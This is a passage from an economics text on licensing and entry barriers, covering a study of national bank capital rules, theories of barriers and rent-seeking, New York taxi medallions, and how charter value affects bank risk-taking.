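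The size of the effect is much less certain. A failure rate cannot be negative, so if the true difference were 8 points, at least 8 per cent of banks just below the line would have failed, twice the average for the whole sample. The first published estimate relies on about 1,100 observations near the line, with each bank counted once per decade. At the average rate, only about 45 of these would be failures.

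The estimates also changed considerably between versions. In an undated early draft that used only the 1880 census, Carlson and colleagues found that protected incumbents' loans grew 22 points more slowly and that their failure rate around the panic of 1893 was about 1 point lower, against an average of 1.6 per cent. The 2019 version used all three censuses and counted failures over the whole decade, which raised the difference in failure rates to about 5 points, and the published figure is about 8. In every version, failures were fewer where entry cost more, which gives some confidence in the direction of the effect.

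### Did less lending make the towns poorer?

Carlson and colleagues conclude that easier entry caused both growth and instability. Their evidence on growth comes from county census data on farming and manufacturing. Counties where a town had crossed the line had lower farm output per person and fewer farms ten years later. They also had less capital in manufacturing after 1880, but about the same manufacturing output and number of workshops.

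The effect on farming looks too large for lending alone to explain. Towns just below the line averaged 1.6 national banks, each with about $223,000 of loans. If those loans grew 12 to 16 percentage points less over ten years, a town would end up with roughly $50,000 less credit. The surrounding county had about 3,000 farms and, judging by the average number of farms per person, about 35,000 people. A loss of $9 to $12 per person comes to $300,000 to $400,000 of farm output a year, at least six times the missing credit.

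Some of the gap may arise because cheap loans can raise output by more than their own value over time, and because the county figures are only a rough guide to what happened around one town. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that something else also differed between the counties, perhaps related to there being fewer farms near towns just above the line. The finding that incumbents lent less is easier to believe than the estimate of what this cost the local economy.

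### Fewer rivals or larger ones?

The higher requirement made new national banks less likely to open and made any that did open larger. Incumbents might have become cautious because they did not fear new competition, or because they feared that any new competitor would be strong.

Carlson and colleagues' published results cover 1,725 incumbents in towns where no new bank opened during the decade. These banks' loans grew 14 to 18 points more slowly above the line, even though the number of competitors had stayed the same. Incumbents also slowed their lending soon after the 1880 census came out, before many newcomers could have arrived. Both findings suggest that banks below the line had been lending freely to keep customers and make their towns less attractive to a new bank. Incumbents had less need to do this once entry became expensive.

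Comparing only towns that gained no new bank can bias the results, but here the bias should work against the finding. A town that attracted no new bank when entry required $50,000 of capital was probably less promising than one that attracted none at $100,000. Lending should therefore have grown more slowly where the requirement was lower, but the study found that it grew faster.

These tests show that the threat of entry matters, but not which kind of entrant incumbents had in mind. Carlson and colleagues think the lower chance of any new rival is the more plausible explanation, partly because some banks below the line also opened with far more than the minimum capital. They acknowledge that their data cannot settle the question.

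State banks could also explain the result, since a founder who could not raise $100,000 might take a state charter instead, and incumbents above the line would then face a different kind of competitor. That alternative was less easy in states where a state charter was about as expensive as a national one or depended on the regulator's discretion. In a separate test of those states, incumbents' loans grew 15 to 21 percentage points more slowly above the line, which is close to the main result but less precisely measured.

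### What happened when others reran the study

Calef and colleagues reproduced all the published tables apart from one small discrepancy in the manufacturing results. They traced it to a program that corrected the record for the town of Fredericksburg only after its first calculation, so the result depended on the order of the steps. The discrepancy barely affected the findings.

Their other tests matter more. The original study replaced extreme values with less extreme ones to limit their influence. Calef and colleagues instead dropped the 1 per cent of banks with the fastest loan growth and the 1 per cent with the slowest, which removed only 72 of 3,077 observations. The estimated effect on lending fell to between 7 and 11 points, and most of the estimates were no longer statistically significant. Dropping banks because of how much they lent can itself bias an estimate of lending, as they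 recognise, but the test shows that a few unusual banks account for a good part of the effect.

The estimated effect on new banks also shrank, to between 0.13 and 0.21 fewer banks per town, with controls for growth in manufacturing and farming, and most of the estimates lost statistical significance. This is partly because the sample was smaller. In the first version of the calculation, the number of towns below the line fell from 441 to 142. A design that compares nearly identical towns should not need many controls, so the weaker estimates are a reason for some caution but do not refute the original result.

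The graphs are weaker evidence than the estimates in the tables. When the graphs covered only towns of 5,000 to 7,000 people and used curves instead of straight lines, the drop in new banks at the population cutoff became a rise. Curves fitted to a few hundred towns can swing sharply at their ends, which is where the jump appears.

Calef and colleagues judged the findings robust with a few exceptions. They reproduced the result on bank failures but did not test it with other controls or sample treatments. The finding that matters most for stability has therefore had less independent testing than the findings on lending.

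### A higher price compared with a closed list

Investors with $100,000 could still open a national bank in towns above the population threshold, so the study cannot show what a complete ban on entry would do. A ban might make incumbents even more careful, or it might let badly run banks survive.

The protected banks were also small and local. An incumbent could not use its protected profits to buy up branches across the country, as the large English banks did. Its failure could harm its town without endangering the whole industry. Fewer failures among thousands of such banks do not show that a national oligopoly would be safe.

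The failure figures also cover only incumbents. New banks might have failed more often than old ones, which would be a further harm of easy entry, or the higher requirement might have screened out weaker newcomers. Either could change the total number of failures in a town without changing the estimate for incumbents.

The conditions of the study ended in 1914, when the Federal Reserve opened and member banks could borrow from it in a panic. After that, a bank's willingness to take risks depended partly on the government help it expected, as well as on how many rivals could enter its town.

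## The economics of entry barriers, 1950s to 1980s

The capital rule for national banks made a new founder in Charlotte raise $50,000 more than an existing bank needed. That extra sum was clearly a barrier. Economists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether a requirement that every founder must meet, such as the first $50,000, is also a barrier. The disagreement matters for licensing because the definition determines which of a cap, a grandfathered rule and an expensive rule for everyone count as barriers.

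### Bain, Stigler and Demsetz

In 1956, Joe Bain defined a barrier to entry as an advantage of established sellers, measured by how far they can keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. He found that industries with large plants and large capital needs tended to be more profitable, and concluded that both were barriers. George Stigler disagreed in 1968, defining a barrier as a cost that firms trying to enter had to bear but firms already in the industry did not. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, point out that under Stigler's definition, the need for a large plant is not a barrier if new firms can build one on the same terms as existing firms.

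Bain's definition is circular because it identifies a barrier by its effect on prices. CentroCompetencia gives the example of a market that the government has closed to new firms but that already has enough firms to keep prices competitive. This market has no barrier in Bain's sense, although nobody can enter. Stigler's definition leaves unclear whether a cost counts if incumbents paid it years ago. McAfee, Mialon and Williams (2003) suggest in *What Is a Barrier to Entry?* that he meant costs that incumbents had never had to pay.

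| Rule | Bain's definition | Stigler's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on licences | A barrier if it keeps prices above the competitive level | A barrier if newcomers must buy what incumbents got free; doubtful once every holder has paid the market price |
| Grandfathered rule | A barrier if the exemption lets incumbents keep prices up | A barrier equal to the cost that only newcomers bear |
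| Costly rule for everyone | A barrier if prices stay above the competitive level | Not a barrier |

A cap on licences is the hardest case for Stigler's definition. If holders can sell their licences, a newcomer has to buy one, but an incumbent who got a licence free gives up the same sum by not selling it. If that forgone sum counts as a cost, incumbents have no advantage, even though the law forbids any increase in the number of firms. McAfee and colleagues conclude that a taxi medallion, the permit a city requires for each cab, is not a barrier under Stigler's definition or under Bain's. Their conclusion about Bain's definition is hard to accept, since a cap on cabs can hold fares up for decades.

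American courts have used both approaches. McAfee and Mialon report that one appeals court, in a 1984 case against AT&T, treated large capital requirements as a barrier, while two years later another used Stigler's definition and found no barriers in insurance. McAfee and Mialon propose a separate category for costs that delay entry. A licence that takes two years to obtain would fall into this category even if every incumbent had waited as long.

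Harold Demsetz objected in 1982 that an economy without legal barriers is not a sensible standard. Even an unregulated market needs property rights, and defining ownership means creating "properly scaled legal barriers to entry", as he put it in a passage quoted by Wright (2007), in *Barriers to Entry*. Few farmers would sow a field, for example, without a title that keeps other people out. On this view, showing that a licence excludes somebody proves very little unless one also shows that it excludes too many or too few.

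Wright (2011), in *The Industrial Organization of Food Carts*, applies Demsetz's remark to New York, where the city charged $200 for most two-year food-cart permits but issued only 3,100 year-round permits and 1,000 seasonal ones. A black market developed, which is good evidence that a permit was worth more than $200 but does not show whether 3,100 was the wrong number.

### Seven firms or three

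A small hypothetical industry shows how to calculate the right number of firms. Buyers will take Q units at a price of 100 − Q. The firms are identical, and each pays 20 per unit plus a fixed cost of 100 a period. Under what economists call Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to make, taking the others' output as given, and the price then falls until everything sells.

If the other firms together make X units, a firm making q units earns (100 − X − q − 20) × q − 100. It earns the most when q = (80 − X) ÷ 2. With n identical firms, X is (n − 1) × q, so each firm makes 80 ÷ (n + 1) units.

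Under free entry, firms enter until another one would make a loss. With seven firms, each makes 10 units, the price is 30, and the margin of 10 on each unit exactly covers the fixed cost. An eighth firm would lose money. The table below compares this outcome with various caps. Consumer surplus is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they paid. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus the firms' profits.

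| Firms | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Total surplus | Concentration index (HHI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1,500 | 800 | 2,300 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 611 | 1,422 | 2,644 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 300 | 1,800 | 2,700 | 3,333 |
| 4 | 36 | 156 | 2,048 | 2,672 | 2,500 |
| 7 (free entry) | 30 | 0 | 2,450 | 2,450 | 1,429 |

Capping the industry at three firms lowers consumer surplus by 650 a period and raises the firms' profits by 900, so total surplus is 250 higher than under free entry. Having four fewer firms saves 400 in fixed costs. This outweighs the loss from output falling from 70 units to 60, because the lost units were worth only 150 more to buyers than they cost to make.

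Free entry attracts too many firms here because a newcomer counts the sales it takes from its rivals as its own gain. When the seventh firm enters, it sells 10 units, but total output rises by only about 1.4 because the other six cut back. Those extra units add about 15 to total surplus, while the firm spends 100 in fixed costs. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, call this the business-stealing effect and give the general result for industries of this kind. Where three firms would be best, seven enter; where five would be best, thirteen do; and where eight would be best, twenty-six do. The waste falls from 7.8 per cent of the largest possible surplus in the first case to 3.8 per cent in the last, even though the number of excess firms rises, because the cases with more entry are those where each firm's fixed cost is smaller.

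Instead of capping the industry at three firms, the state could charge a licence fee, as Mankiw and Whinston suggest, and let anyone who pays it enter. At 300 a period, three firms would break even, a fourth would lose money, and the treasury would collect the 900 that a cap gives to incumbents.

If the licence instead requires each firm to spend 300 a period on staff and equipment, three firms again survive and the price is again 40, but the firms spend the 900 on compliance and total surplus is only 1,800. The requirement would have to produce at least 650 of some other benefit each period, such as safety, to match free entry. A grandfathered duty would work more like the cap. If it cost newcomers 160 a period and exempted three incumbents, a fourth firm would stay out because it could earn only 156 before that cost, and each incumbent would keep its 300. The cap, the fee, the compliance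 rule and the grandfathered duty all lead to the same price and concentration, but they differ in who receives the 900, if anyone does.

### When a cap makes things worse

Mankiw and Whinston's result depends on several conditions. Entry must involve a fixed cost, products must be identical, and firms must charge more than the cost of an extra unit. As rivals enter, each firm's output must fall while total output rises. The regulator must control the number of firms but not their prices, and must value a pound of profit the same as a pound saved by a consumer. Someone who cares mainly about consumers would reject the cap of three.

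The argument is weaker when firms sell different products, because a newcomer then offers buyers something they could not get before and cannot capture its full value in the price. Mankiw and Whinston show that free entry can produce too few firms in this case. Their result also does not justify every cap a legislature might choose. In the example, a cap of one firm leaves total surplus at 2,300, lower than under free entry.

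The assumption about prices may be the least likely to hold. With only three firms, an agreement to restrict output is easier to reach and enforce. If the three together produced 40 units, as a monopolist would, the price would be 60 and total surplus would fall to 2,100. The four leading Scottish banks failed to agree on how to divide up the country in 1756, but Germany's remaining private banks of issue agreed on interest rates in 1887.

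The model also takes costs as given. If the pressure of open entry led firms to cut unit costs from 20 to 16, seven firms would produce a total surplus of about 2,773, more than the capped industry produces at a unit cost of 20. The model also has no bank failures, so it leaves out the possibility that protected profits make firms more careful.

A regulator would need to know fixed costs, demand and how firms compete before choosing how many firms to allow. McAfee and colleagues remark that industries with too many firms are generally hard to identify. One of the first attempts to measure the problem, *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, used data on listening and advertising prices in 135 American cities. It had to infer the stations' costs by assuming that stations had entered until one more would be unprofitable. A regulator who had already closed the industry could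 not use that method, because a cap stops entry long before profits run out.

### Spending the profit to get the licence

The cap of three looked better than free entry because the 900 of profit counted as a gain. Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that firms might spend much of that profit competing for it. Anne Krueger called such spending "rent-seeking" in her 1974 work on import licences.

*The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner 1974) compares the pursuit of protected profits to theft. Theft does more than move wealth from one person to another, because thieves spend time on burglary that they could have spent on useful work, and householders buy locks. A protected profit similarly attracts effort from firms trying to get it or keep it.

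At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a licence that earns 300 a period for ever is worth 3,000, since 3,000 invested elsewhere would also earn 300 a period. Suppose ten equally placed companies compete for the three licences. Each has a three-in-ten chance of winning 3,000, so each can justify spending up to 900 on lawyers, lobbyists and applications. Together they might spend 9,000, the full value of the licences. At 10 per cent, that is equivalent to 900 a period. Total surplus falls from 2,700 to 1,800, well below the 2,450 under free entry.

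Posner assumes this outcome. In his model, competition for a monopoly continues until the expected profit from winning is zero, and the cost of the contest does not vary with its scale. Both assumptions maximise the waste. If everyone knows that the minister's cousin owns one of the companies, the other nine will spend little. But the cap improves on free entry by only 250 a period, so it becomes the worse policy once firms spend more than about 28 per cent of the 900 on the contest.

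The loss also depends on what firms spend the money on. Money paid to the state can still be used for other things, whereas a year of a lobbyist's work is used up. Much of what the Bank of England paid for protection from large rivals went to the government as loans, so it remained available for other uses. An auction of the three licences would raise 9,000 for the treasury and leave total surplus at 2,700, provided that nobody spent much on arguing about the auction rules.

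Posner thought regulated industries probably accounted for a large part of the total cost of monopoly in America. Private price-fixing was illegal, but a regulator could legally keep out newcomers and control prices. He averaged several estimates of how much regulation had raised air fares and got 66 per cent. If that is right, about 40 cents of every dollar passengers paid was above the competitive price. The estimate does not measure how much of that money the airlines spent on winning and keeping their position.

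### Why an industry might ask for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler turned from the effects of entry barriers to their origin. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both. The cost to each customer is usually too small to justify the effort of opposing the regulation.

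He also explained why an industry would rather have protection from new entrants than cash. A subsidy open to all attracts newcomers, who compete the benefit away. If the government paid every firm in the invented industry 36 a period, two more firms would enter, and all nine would again earn nothing. Capping the industry at three firms would give each incumbent 300.

Stigler pointed out that America's Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also noted that the number of federally licensed trucking carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew greatly. Mergers alone can reduce the number of firms, as they did in Scottish banking before 1844, but many people wanted to enter trucking. By the time Stigler wrote, truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications for new certificates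 a year. The Scottish record has no comparable count of would-be founders.

His statistical tests gave his argument less support. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where it was larger and more concentrated in cities, because such groups could organise more easily. Across eleven occupations, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. His evidence on truck weight limits in the early 1930s was stronger. States set looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railways' hauls were long enough that trucks hardly threatened them, and where roads were good, although a government concerned only about road damage would also allow heavier trucks on good roads.

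Stigler thought politicians tend to give small firms more than their share of the benefits of protection, because small firms have votes. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 per cent. An industry can therefore be closed to new entrants for the benefit of its existing firms and remain fairly unconcentrated.

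Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although it has become the standard reference for the idea. Stigler's article argued against the public-interest view, which holds that governments regulate to correct market failures such as bank runs. Defenders of this view can point out that many industries fight new regulation. A 2021 article in ProMarket argues that such cases are too numerous to ignore and that Stigler's theory is weak at explaining how regulation begins. The theory may be better at explaining what happens afterwards, when firms have adapted to the regulator and the public has lost interest.

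The two theories can also be true of the same rule. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman softened Stigler's claim. Requiring proof that a new drug is safe may protect patients, yet large companies can afford the tests much more easily than small ones. Peel's bargain of 1844 had a public aim, control of the currency, but in return it protected the existing banks of issue. Evidence that incumbents gained from such a law does not prove that the public lost. Ministers who can name a public aim must still show that closing the list was necessary to achieve it.

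### The transitional gains trap

Protection can remain in place after it stops benefiting the protected firms. In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) asked why many industries with government help seemed to do no better than others. He answered that the gain had gone to whoever was in the industry when the help began.

In the invented industry, the first three holders get their licences free, though each is worth 3,000. When one of them retires, a buyer pays 3,000 for the licence and earns 300 a period, a normal 10 per cent return. Consumers still pay 40, but the buyer does no better than an investor in any other business. If the state then reopens entry, profits and the value of the licence both fall to zero. The buyer loses 3,000, while the original holder keeps the money from the sale.

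Consumers' gains from reopening the industry are not always large enough to compensate the licence holders. With three licences, reopening would save consumers 650 a period, worth 6,500 at the same discount rate, but the licences are worth 9,000. Under a cap of one, free entry would be worth 16,500 to consumers and the monopoly licence would be worth 15,000, so consumers could buy out the holder and still gain. Even then, somebody would have to collect the money from a large number of people who each gained a little.

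Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, written before ride-hailing apps arrived, thought New York could no longer deregulate its taxis because doing so would wipe out drivers' savings. He doubted that opening the market gradually would help, since few people would buy an asset that was certain to lose value. Dublin had found a partial answer by giving new licences to established operators, who could sell them to newcomers to recover some of their loss.

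A legislature can make the trap smaller by setting an end date at the start. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a licence that earns 300 a period is worth about 1,840 if it lasts ten periods and 3,000 if it is permanent. A buyer who pays 1,840 for the ten-period licence loses nothing when it expires. This works only if the end date is credible, which it was not for Italy's banks of issue.

### New York's taxi medallions

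New York has required a medallion for each yellow cab since 1937. According to *Rise, Fall, and Implications of the NYC Medallion Market*, medallions had no market value until about 1947. A cap on medallions has no value to their owners until it keeps someone out. Later owners had to pay for their medallions, and an FTC working paper reports that many economists saw medallion systems as a windfall for the first generation of owners.

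Marron (2010), in *DC's New Mayor Should Say No to Taxi Medallions*, puts the price of an independent driver's medallion at $610,000 to $620,000 in October 2010. He assumed that a buyer would want an 8 per cent return, which implied a profit of almost $50,000 a year from the cap alone. A buyer at that price would have needed the whole $50,000 to earn a normal return.

By 2013 the price had reached about $1.05 million. Cheap credit probably caused some of the rise. If buyers had accepted a 5 per cent return instead of 8, the same yearly profit would have supported a price of nearly $1 million. Bagchi's *A Tale of Two Cities* finds that medallion prices in New York and Chicago tended to be higher when interest rates were lower.

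When companies such as Uber and Lyft arrived, they needed no medallions, because medallions covered only picking up people who hailed a cab in the street. Other licensed cars could carry passengers who had booked, and a phone made booking almost as quick as hailing. Issuing banknotes had lost its value to English banks in much the same way when customers turned to cheques. In both cases, the licence stayed closed to new entrants, but business moved to services it did not cover.

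The average price of an individual medallion had fallen to $872,000 by October 2014, according to a New York Times report reprinted in VI Consortium's *As Uber Continues To See Rapid Growth, Taxi Medallion Price Plummets* (2014). The city's taxi commission had been publishing figures that showed flat prices, but withdrew them after the newspaper asked about them. Taxis and the Law's *The Great Medallion Crash of 2014* (2015) gives a price of $805,000 for a few weeks later. CBS News' *How much is a NYC taxi medallion worth these days?* reports that medallions sold for $325,000 to $750,000 in 2016, and that one sold for $241,000 in March 2017.

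The $1.3 million peak reported by CBS News matches the price of corporate medallions, which fleets could own, so it exaggerates the fall for individual drivers. The $241,000 sale may also have been unusual. Business Insider's *New numbers show just how much New York's taxi cab owners have lost* reports that a former taxi commissioner told Crain's about an independent valuation of $575,000 for a bankruptcy case. On that valuation, a driver who bought at the 2013 peak had lost about $475,000. Bagchi finds that medallion prices had fallen by roughly half in New York and four-fifths in Chicago by 2016, and links lower prices to wider use of Uber and Lyft.

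The losses also threatened lenders. Credit unions in New York and other cities had made loans secured on taxi medallions, as CU Times' *Official Questions Taxi Medallions Value* (2014) describes, so their safety depended partly on the cap continuing to work. When lenders accept a closed licence as secure collateral, the risk of reopening can spread to the banking system.

Owners could not count on the courts to compensate them for their losses. When Milwaukee lifted its cap, permit holders claimed that the city had taken their property. Richard Posner, by then a federal judge, wrote that the claim "borders on the absurd", according to The Daily Signal's *Taxi Monopolies Hurt Opportunity*. The holders still had the right to run a taxi, which was what the permit gave them. They had paid for protection from other taxis, but the city had never promised them that.

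## Protected profits and risk-taking in banks, 1935 to the present

According to the theory of charter value, protected profits make a bank's owners careful. American lawmakers relied on a similar idea in 1935, when they made it much harder to open a bank. Economists have since developed theories for and against this idea, and the evidence is inconclusive.

### The limits of 1935

In 1929 the United States had nearly 25,500 banks but only about 1,000 branches outside the banks' home cities. According to the magazine Financial History (2023), almost 8,000 banks closed between 1929 and 1935, many by merging into surviving banks. Many supervisors blamed unrestrained competition. They thought it had pushed banks to pay too much for deposits and then make risky loans to cover the cost.

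Congress responded first with the Banking Act of 1933, which created federal deposit insurance. Shughart explains in *A Public Choice Perspective of the Banking Act of 1933* that the Act also reaffirmed existing limits on branches, banned interest on demand deposits and let the Federal Reserve cap the interest that its member banks paid on savings. The FDIC, which insures deposits, writes in its history of the period that the cap was meant to prevent "ruinous competition".

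Two years later, the U.S. Congress treated old and new banks differently in the *Banking Act of 1935*. Federal Reserve member banks that were already licensed and operating stayed insured "without application or approval". For a later applicant, officials had to consider its capital, management and future earnings prospects, and the convenience and needs of the community. A state bank outside the Federal Reserve could open without insurance, but it then had to compete for deposits with insured banks nearby.

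Although the Act set no maximum number of banks, its tests of earnings and community needs allowed officials to refuse an applicant because the town already had enough banks, a ground that European banking law now forbids. In practice, the United States had moved from open licensing to licensing at officials' discretion, and had grandfathered existing banks.

### How many new banks the limits prevented

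Sam Peltzman thought the timing of the limits on new banks explained their purpose. In a passage quoted in *Entry into U.S. Banking Markets*, he wrote that Congress designed them to prevent another collapse like that of the early 1930s. His *Entry in commercial banking* (1965) compared the years before the 1935 Act with 1936 to 1962 and concluded that the limits had cut the rate at which new banks opened by at least half.

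His method probably exaggerated the effect of restricting entry. He adjusted for bank profits because people are keener to open banks when banking pays well. But restricting entry itself raises profits. Treating those profits as if they were independent of the restriction predicts too many new banks for the restricted years, which makes the shortfall look too large. Linda and Franklin Edwards reworked his data in 1974 and found that he had overstated the effect, though they agreed it was substantial.

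A count of bank openings supports the same conclusion. New and reopened banks averaged about 1.7 per cent of existing banks a year from 1921 to 1935, excluding 1933 and 1934, when many suspended banks reopened. The average fell to 0.7 per cent from 1936 to 1962. In a country with 14,000 banks, those rates amount to about 240 and 100 new or reopened banks a year. The count cannot separate the effect of the law from the effects of the war and investors' memories of the Depression, but it is hard to explain a gap that lasted 27 years by the war and those memories alone.

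The restrictions then loosened without a change in the statute. James Saxon, who became Comptroller of the Currency in 1961, granted national charters much more freely than his predecessors. Entry fell back by the end of his term in 1966 but rose again from 1968. From 1962 to 1983, it averaged about the same rate as before 1935.

Bank failures seldom exceeded ten a year between 1943 and 1974. Limits on entry may have helped keep failures low, but so may deposit insurance, which had ended most runs, rapid economic growth, and the large holdings of government bonds that banks had at the end of World War II. The low failure rate also continued for more than a decade after James Saxon became Comptroller of the Currency in 1961 and eased entry.

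### Competition from branches in the 1920s

The belief behind the limits, that too much competition had caused the failures, is doubtful. Carlson and Mitchener (2005), in *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability*, set out to explain why states that allowed branches had fewer bank failures in the Depression, even though banks with branches were more likely to fail than banks with a single office. If branches made banks safer by spreading their loans over many places, banks with branches should have been less likely to fail.

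They attributed this to branches, which had driven weak competitors out of business before the Depression began. The number of branches rose from 1,281 in 1920 to 3,518 in 1930, while the number of banks fell from 29,715 to 23,855. A branch was cheaper to open than a new bank, and it could send deposits wherever borrowers would pay the most. A badly run local bank that had survived for lack of competition now had to improve, sell out or close.

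To test this, Carlson and Mitchener looked at national banks, which could open almost no branches outside their home cities. In 1925, the nearly 8,000 national banks outside California had only 18 such branches. These banks could not spread their own risks much, so if they failed less often in states where state-chartered banks were opening branches, competition was a more likely reason than diversification.

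National banks in those states merged and closed voluntarily more often. Where branches' share of all bank offices in 1922 was 10 percentage points higher, voluntary closures over the following years were about 50 per cent higher. Banking also became more concentrated there, but by 1929 it was less profitable, which suggests that the remaining banks were competing harder. Between 1927 and 1930, national bank failures were 35 per cent lower where the share of bank offices belonging to state banks' branch networks was 10 percentage points higher. National banks' own branching made no measurable difference.

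Part of this effect is due to timing, since a bank that sold itself in 1925 could not fail in 1930. Its depositors still benefited, because they got their money. A more serious doubt is that branches may have spread in states that were doing well anyway. Carlson and Mitchener adjusted for business and farm failures. The result also held without California, where branching had gone furthest, but the estimated fall in bank failures was then even larger, about 60 per cent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The figures also end in 1930, before the worst of the crisis.

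In a later study, *Branch Banking as a Device for Discipline*, Carlson and Mitchener followed individual Californian banks through the Depression. They found that single-office banks competing with branch networks, especially the Bank of America's, changed how they operated and were more likely to survive than those without such competition.

This seems to contradict the finding from the national bank era that incumbents failed less often where opening a bank cost more, but the competitors were different. In the earlier period the threat was usually another small bank with one office, and incumbents responded by lending more freely. In the 1920s it was often a branch of a large bank with lower costs, which a local bank could not keep out by lending more. Competition from strong banks may remove weak ones, while the threat of more small banks makes incumbents careless. The English six-partner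 rule had kept out strong competitors while letting in weak ones.

### What a bank has to lose

With deposit insurance, insured depositors no longer had to worry about their bank's loans. The Banking Act of 1935 charged every bank the same premium, one-twelfth of 1 per cent of its deposits a year. A bank with $1.2 million of deposits paid $1,000 whether it held government bonds or lent to speculators. Its owners kept the profit if a risky loan succeeded, and the insurer bore much of the loss if the bank failed. Economists call this temptation to take risks at somebody else's expense moral hazard.

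It is therefore surprising that the system worked for so long. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) asked why serious trouble began only in the early 1980s. He argued that banks had long avoided excessive risk because they had valuable charters to lose, but that greater competition then reduced the value of those charters.

If a bank earns a profit of p each period, and £1 next period is worth £0.90 today, its profits from now on are worth p + 0.9p + 0.81p and so on, which makes its charter worth 10p. A gamble that brings in an extra g with a probability of 0.9 and destroys the bank with a probability of 0.1 has an expected gain of 0.9g and an expected loss of 0.1 × 10p, or p. The gamble is therefore worth taking only if 0.9g is greater than p.

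Suppose g is 5, which makes the expected gain 4.5. A bank that earns 10 a period refuses the gamble because its expected loss, 10, is larger than that gain. A bank that earns 2 accepts it. The safer bank need not be better managed or more honest, since the banks differ only in that its owners have five times as much to lose. The same rule applies if the bank can gamble every period instead of once.

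The gamble can attract the owners and still produce a net loss overall. If the bank's failure costs the deposit insurer 60, the insurer expects to lose 6, which is more than the owners' expected gain of 4.5, even before counting the lost charter.

Charter value restrains owners only while they expect to keep the charter. If a bank earning 10 a period knows it will lose its licence at the end of this one, it has only this period's 10 at stake. Its expected loss from gambling falls from 10 to 1, so it too accepts the gamble. The same happens at a bank already close to failure. Licences with a fixed end date would reduce the losses from reopening an industry later, but they may make their holders less careful as the date approaches.

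### Keeley's evidence

A working-paper version of *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* describes a sample of 85 large banking firms from 1970 to 1986. Keeley could not observe charter value directly, so he used a version of Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the book value of its assets. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 on its books and owes 94. If its shares are worth 9, the whole bank is valued at 103, and q is 1.03. The shares are worth 3 more than the shareholders' book capital of 6, and that difference is a rough estimate of the charter's value.

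Keeley found that banks with a higher q held more capital relative to their assets, measured at market prices. They also paid less interest on large certificates of deposit. Insurance did not fully cover these certificates, so investors stood to lose money if the bank failed. The lower rate therefore suggests that investors considered banks with a higher q safer.

The result for capital arises partly because q and the capital ratio are both calculated from the share price. If the share price in the example falls so that the shares are worth 5 instead of 9, q falls to 0.99, and capital at market value falls from 8.7 to 5.1 per cent of the bank's value. The interest on certificates of deposit is more convincing evidence because it is not calculated from the share price.

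Tobin's q may also measure charter value badly. In *Charter value, Tobin's Q and bank risk during the subprime financial crisis*, Jones, Miller and Yeager (2011) point out that q rose considerably in the 1990s and later, although deregulation was still increasing competition. They conclude that q is a poor guide to a charter's worth but still has some use for ranking banks. Keeley's comparisons between banks are therefore more reliable than any claim about how far charter values fell over time.

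New banks had been opening at the old, unrestricted rate since the 1960s, so the limits on new charters can hardly have been protecting profits just before the failures began. Other protections did disappear later. States relaxed limits on branches and on companies that owned several banks, savings institutions gained many of the powers of banks, and investment firms such as Merrill Lynch offered accounts that worked much like bank accounts and paid market interest.

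The FDIC's history of its first fifty years also linked falling entry barriers to lower charter values and predicted that a more competitive industry would have more failures. But the bank failures of 1983, the most in any year since 1939, also followed a deep recession and very high interest rates. Savings institutions that had lent at low fixed rates for decades would have lost money even without new competitors. Lower charter value does not explain those first losses, though it may explain why some institutions then gambled with what they had left.

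### Capital rules and limits on deposit rates

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz found in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000) that requiring a bank's owners to put in more capital has two opposite effects on risk-taking. Owners lose the extra capital if the bank fails, which discourages gambling. But capital costs a bank more than deposits do, so the requirement also reduces its yearly profit and hence the value of its charter, which encourages gambling because the owners have less to lose.

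In the earlier example, the bank earning 2 accepts a gamble with an expected gain of 4.5. Suppose it must hold capital of k. Failure would destroy this capital too, adding 0.1k to the expected loss. If capital cost no more than deposits, 25 would be enough to stop the gamble, since the expected loss would be 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. But if each unit of capital costs 0.04 a period more than a unit of deposits, holding 25 reduces the bank's profit from 2 to 1. The expected loss is then only 3.5, so the bank still gambles. Stopping the gamble would take about 42 of capital. If capital cost 0.1 more than deposits, no amount would work, because each unit would reduce the charter's value by as much as it added to the owners' stake.

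Hellmann and his colleagues therefore argued for adding a ceiling on deposit rates. If the bank has 100 of deposits and a ceiling lets it pay 3 percentage points less interest, its profit rises from 2 to 5, and the gamble is no longer worthwhile. The extra profit comes from depositors, who receive 3 less each period. In the model, combining a ceiling with capital rules can achieve the same safety at a lower cost than capital rules alone.

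A ceiling on deposit interest protects charter value only if the extra profit lasts, and free entry makes that difficult. New banks can open to share the profit, and if they are not allowed to offer higher interest, they can attract depositors with convenient branches or free services until the cost of these services uses up the profit. The American ceilings had this weakness from the 1960s, when new charters became easier to get. Depositors also moved their money to investment accounts that the ceilings did not cover, and by the mid-1980s the government had removed nearly all the ceilings.

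In this theory, capital rules could still replace a closed licence, depending on how far the cost of capital exceeds the cost of deposits. Economists dispute the size of that gap. Banks have an interest in exaggerating it, and part of it comes from tax rules and government guarantees that favour borrowing.

### How high loan rates can make borrowers riskier

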